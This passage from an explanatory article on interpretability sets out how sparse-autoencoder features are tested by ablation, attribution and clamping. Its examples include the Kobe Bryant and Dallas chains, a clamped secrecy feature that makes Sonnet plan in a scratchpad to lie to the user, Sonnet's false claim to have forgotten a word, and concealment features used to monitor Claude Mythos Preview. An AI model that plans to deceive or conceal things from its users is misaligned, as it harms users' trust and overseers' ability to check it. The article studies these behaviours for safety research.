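| 1,200–26,700 | 3,548 | 0.888 |
| 26,700–592,200 | 33 | 0.964 |

In the same units, Sonnet's thresholds are about 1.0, 0.4 and 0.08 mentions per million tokens, in the lowest row or just below it. A feature may be active on several tokens per mention, and weakly active on related text, so mentions and activations don't match exactly. Still, a city near the threshold might well gain or lose its feature if Anthropic retrained the dictionary. The lowest row contains only 127 features, and their similarities vary widely.

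Sonnet's autoencoders might be more repeatable than these TopK autoencoders because they were trained with a sparsity penalty. Paulo and Belrose found that penalty-trained autoencoders were more stable, but Song and colleagues found the opposite after choosing the settings for each type that gave the most consistent features.

Frequency is only part of the explanation. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), activation frequency alone scored 0.610 at predicting which features would recur, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Six statistics from a single run together scored 0.869.

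The kind of feature matters as well. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 dictionaries on GPT-2 and compared features that recurred in at least 95% of the other runs with features that recurred in at most 5%. The unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens, against 0.44% for the stable ones. They also tended to respond to punctuation or word fragments, while the stable ones more often responded to phrases and broader meanings. A feature for Rosalind Franklin is rarely active but concerns meaning, so these results don't settle how stable it would be.

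Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the directions of individual unstable features changed between runs, but together the features spanned much the same space in the model's activity. A second run on Sonnet might therefore divide the rarer London boroughs differently without losing what the first run captured about them.

### Moving away from a complete account

A complete set of features would have served the ambitious goal of reverse-engineering models, which is no longer the main goal at either Anthropic or Google DeepMind. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Nanda, Engels and colleagues, described how DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems whose solutions would directly help make advanced AI go well.

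A year later, Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The team had mainly tried to fully understand how models work by breaking them into interpretable components and explaining how they interact. It now gives more weight to research that could help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including monitoring models for misaligned behaviour that they don't put into words. Lindsey points to real incidents of unwanted behaviour and to newer models such as Claude Mythos 5.2, which is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

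## What changes when the Kobe Bryant and secrecy features are altered

The passages that activate a feature show what it responds to, but not whether it affects the model's output. Templeton and colleagues point out that a feature could in principle respond reliably to one subject and have no function, so researchers also have to alter the feature and observe how the output changes, if it does.

### Ablation, attribution and clamping

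Ablation sets one feature to zero at one token and lets the rest of the model run as usual. The model scores every possible next token, and a higher score makes a token more likely. To measure the effect of an ablation, the team compared the scores of the right answer and a wrong one. If ablating a feature narrows the gap between them, the feature was supporting the right answer.

The drawback is cost, because every active feature at every token needs its own run of the model. With 200 active features per token, a 15-token prompt would take 3,000 runs. Attribution is a fast estimate of the same effect:

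$$\text{attribution}_i = f_i \,(\mathbf{g} \cdot \mathbf{d}_i)$$

Here *f* and **d** are the feature's value and direction, as before, and **g** is the gradient. The gradient gives the change in the gap between the two scores for a tiny change in each number in the residual stream. One calculation gives the gradient for the whole prompt, so estimating each feature's effect takes little extra computation. If a feature has a value of 5 and each unit widens the gap by 0.1, its attribution is 0.5. Ablation might give a different figure, because attribution is calculated as if the effect stayed proportional to the feature's value all the way down to zero.

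Clamping holds a feature at a chosen value *c*. The dictionary reconstructs only part of the model's activity, so the team changed one feature in the reconstruction and then added back the unexplained remainder untouched. The new activity is therefore:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + (c - f_i)\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

The team applied this change at every token and could also choose negative values, which the encoder never produces. Interesting results usually required values outside the range the feature had reached in the training text. Templeton and colleagues suspect this is because a concept normally activates several related features at once, while they were changing only one. They mostly tried values between −10 and 10 times the feature's maximum. At around 100 times the maximum, Sonnet typically produced nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely.

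In the best-known case, researchers clamped the Golden Gate Bridge feature to 10 times its maximum activation, and Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge. This is good evidence for the feature's label. The researchers had chosen the label using only passages where the feature was active, but it also matched the effect of clamping the feature in a conversation where it would otherwise have been inactive.

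Ablating a feature tests whether it contributed to a particular answer, while clamping it tests what it can make the model do, even in situations where it normally wouldn't contribute.

### Kobe Bryant and the capital of California

The team gave Sonnet the unfinished sentence "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is". Bryant played for the Los Angeles Lakers, so the answer is Sacramento, but the sentence mentions neither the team nor the city nor the state. The researchers compared the score for "Sacramento" with the score for "Albany", the likeliest alternative among capitals that are a single token. These five features, all from the 1M dictionary, had the largest ablation effects:

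- Kobe Bryant
- California, which is most active on text that follows a mention of the state
- capital cities
- Los Angeles, which is also active on the city's telephone area codes
- the Los Angeles Lakers

Attribution picked out the same five features in a different order. Choosing the most active features would have missed most of them, because the Lakers feature ranked 70th by activation, California 97th and Los Angeles 162nd. Across this prompt and one about emotions, the correlation with ablation was about 0.81 for attribution and only 0.12 for activation.

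The emotional prompt, "John says, 'I want to be alone right now.' John feels", shows why a feature's activation is a poor guide to its effect on the output. The features that did most to favour "sad" over "happy" were for wanting to be alone and for sadness. The most active features included one for the "be" in "want to be" and one for the word "alone", which describe the wording and not what John probably feels.

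The five Kobe Bryant features might have had an effect merely because they relate to the subject. To check this, the researchers asked the model about the biggest rival of Bryant's team, a question whose expected answer begins with "Boston". The Bryant and Lakers features again had the largest effects, followed by features for sports rivalries, enemies and competitors. The California and Los Angeles features now had little effect, as expected, since the state is irrelevant to that question.

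Templeton and colleagues call the example "somewhat cherry-picked". When they used a different wrong answer for comparison, the method sometimes found general features for trivia questions or geography. On some other prompts, it found mainly features for the input or output words. They suspect that most of the relevant computation for those prompts happens before or after the middle layer.

The experiment also can't show the order of the steps, because all five features come from the same layer, so none can be computed from another. The results are consistent with a chain from Bryant to the Lakers to California to Sacramento, but tracing such a chain requires features from many layers.

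### From Dallas to Austin in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced such a chain in a later model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They built a replacement model that approximates Haiku's neurons with 30 million features spread across all its layers. For a given prompt, they could then graph how the active features influence one another and the answer.

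Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to promote "Austin". Haiku also uses a shortcut, in parallel, that skips the Texas step.

The graph describes the replacement model, so the team checked it against Haiku itself by clamping groups of features to negative values. Suppressing the Dallas group weakened the Texas group but barely changed the features for naming a capital, and Haiku answered with other state capitals. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made Haiku give answers that were not capitals.

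In the most convincing test, the researchers swapped Texas for California. They found Haiku's California features using a matching prompt about Oakland, then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. Haiku answered "Sacramento", which a memorised link between Dallas and Austin couldn't produce. Other swaps also worked, although some that used something other than a US state needed a stronger intervention.

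Lindsey and colleagues caution that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases are successes. *ADAG* (2026) repeated the Dallas question in the open model Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, steering one group of components at a time. Steering a group labelled "capital city first token" made "Texas" the most likely answer, at 93%. Steering the "Dallas Texas" group left Austin at 53%, with Oklahoma at 22% and Atlanta at 12%. But many groups with labels about other states and their capitals hardly affected the answer, so a relevant-sounding label doesn't guarantee that a group affects the answer much.

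### The secrecy feature

Feature 1M/268551, "secrecy or discreetness", covers innocent discretion as well as sinister concealment. One of its top passages is about black operations, and another is about someone who could have helped a synagogue under a pseudonym. Others mention blood that must flow "only in the shadows", secret laws that bind companies, and a good deed that the reader needn't tell anyone about. All five involve hiding something, but none is clearly about lying.

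Templeton and colleagues clamped the secrecy feature to 5 times its maximum and gave Sonnet a scratchpad, where it could write out its reasoning before answering. In the scratchpad, Sonnet planned to lie to the user and keep a secret. They present this as a demonstration and don't report how often it happened.

None of the five passages goes as far as a plan to lie. Templeton and colleagues say their method could mislead if a feature's effects differ from what its activating texts suggest, though they had seen no evidence of this. The mismatch here is mild, since people often lie to protect a secret, but "secrecy" describes what activates the feature better than what happened when the team clamped it.

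### Asking Sonnet to forget a word

In a related test, the team asked Sonnet to "forget" a word. A language model can't do this, because the word is still in the text it is processing. Without any clamping, Sonnet nevertheless claimed to have forgotten it.

The researchers found a feature for internal conflicts and dilemmas (1M/284095) that was active just before Sonnet's final response. When they clamped it there to twice its maximum, Sonnet revealed the word and explained that it could not really forget information. Clamping a feature for openness and honesty (1M/560566) also produced a truthful answer.

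The conflict feature is the more surprising of the two, because it would have been hard to predict that more inner conflict would make the model more honest. Templeton and colleagues use this result to argue for dictionary learning over methods that require researchers to decide in advance what to look for.

### Whether Sonnet is secretive in ordinary use

The clamping experiment shows that the secrecy feature can cause secretive behaviour, but not that Sonnet is secretive without clamping. The experiment set the feature to 5 times its maximum in the training text. Hewitt's vector produced different tasks at different strengths, which suggests that behaviour at an extreme value is an unreliable guide to behaviour at a normal one.

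Clamping can also override what training has taught a model to do. When the team clamped a feature for hatred and slurs to 20 times its maximum activation, Sonnet alternated between racist abuse and condemning itself for it. This doesn't show that Sonnet is normally racist, just as secretive behavior under clamping doesn't show that it is normally secretive.

Better evidence would show that the secrecy feature is active when Sonnet conceals something of its own accord, and that ablating the feature makes Sonnet more open. Templeton and colleagues report neither. The "forget" test comes closer, because the false claim was Sonnet's normal response. But the feature they noticed in that test represents dilemmas, and they strengthened it instead of removing it, so the test doesn't show what produced the false claim. Sonnet may also have been playing along with an impossible request, which is a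 milder fault than hiding something from the user.

Templeton and colleagues distinguish between knowing about lies, being capable of lying, and actually lying. A model's training text includes many stories of betrayal, so they think features for deception should surprise nobody and should not change anyone's view of how dangerous models are. They think it is more useful to ask when these features activate. They also say their work shows only that many features are plausibly useful for safety, not that any of them actually is.

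### Features compared with other ways of steering

Researchers can also steer a model without a dictionary. They can subtract the model's average activity on texts that don't contain a concept from its average activity on texts that do, then add the resulting vector to the model's activity. Templeton and colleagues tried this on seven concepts, using only one or two examples of each kind of text and adjusting the strength by hand.

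For secrecy, sycophancy, code errors, self-improving AI and making methamphetamine, the features could usefully steer Sonnet and the vectors could not. For gender bias and agreement, the two methods worked about equally well. The comparison favours features because the team chose seven concepts for which feature steering had already succeeded. Templeton and colleagues expected that vectors built from more examples might do as well or better.

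Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, ran a much larger comparison on two Gemma 2 models, with 500 concepts for each of the four layers they tested. Another language model rated each response from 0 to 2 for including the concept, following the user's instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{\dfrac{1}{\text{concept}} + \dfrac{1}{\text{instruction}} + \dfrac{1}{\text{fluency}}}$$

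A response that fails completely on any one of the three scores zero. A model that talks about the Golden Gate Bridge whatever the question would therefore do badly. These are some of the average scores:

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.894 |
| LoRA, which finetunes a small set of added weights | 0.615 |
| Difference between averages | 0.239 |
| Dictionary feature with a matching label | 0.165 |
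| Dictionary feature that best detects the concept | 0.157 |

Wu and colleagues took differences between averages, as Anthropic did, but built each vector from 144 examples. With that much data, the vectors beat the features, so the advantage Anthropic found for features probably depends on having very few examples. The last two rows show that choosing the feature that best detects a concept did not improve steering.

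*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) offers an explanation, also based on Gemma 2. It gives each feature an input score, for how well its activations match the words it promotes, and an output score, for how well those words match its effect on the model's writing. Features with high output scores steered the model much better, while those with high input scores were relatively ineffective even when they seemed relevant. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) likewise found that steering is worse than it could be when features are chosen only by how closely they track a behaviour.

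AxBench may understate how well dictionary features can steer a model. Wu and colleagues attributed part of the poor result to shallow automatic labels, and their main test added a multiple of the feature's direction, whereas Anthropic clamped the feature. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) clamped the features and labelled them by matching their activity to the tags people had put on Stack Exchange posts. The best-matched features steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as LoRA, but not as well as prompting.

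Jørgensen and Hansen were surprised that this hardly depended on screening features for their effect on output. If the labels are good enough, what activates a feature may predict its effects better than the earlier work suggests. But they kept only the 50 best matches for each forum and layer, so their results show that some features steer well but don't establish that a good one exists for any given concept.

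Even a well-chosen feature may steer a model only at impractically high strengths. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) selected features that had some effect on a model's output and searched for the strength at which each would steer it. In one layer of a 9-billion-parameter model, 2.7% of the features did not respond at any strength tested, but in a later layer 46% did not. A failed clamping experiment is therefore weak evidence that a feature has no function.

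Steering can also harm other parts of a model's behavior. Anthropic's follow-up on Claude 3 Sonnet, *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), described the company's May experiments as qualitative and tested whether steering could reduce social biases. It could, but it also lowered performance somewhat, according to the summary in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* found that steering against stereotypes worked as intended in pretrained models, but in fine-tuned models it mainly suppressed unrelated outputs. Sonnet is also fine-tuned. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "controlled damage", and this damage makes it more useful to researchers checking what a feature does than in a product.

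### Concealment features in Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic has since used features related to concealment to examine a much newer model, Claude Mythos Preview. The model's April 2026 system card (a published account of its testing) describes this work.

Templeton and colleagues wanted to know when such features activate, and reading a feature's activity during a task comes closer to answering that. It also avoids the main weakness of the 2024 secrecy experiment, which forced the feature to an unnatural strength. But a feature like 1M/268551 would also be active on text about an anonymous donation. An active concealment feature is therefore a good reason to read the transcript closely and check whether the model was hiding something it should have disclosed.
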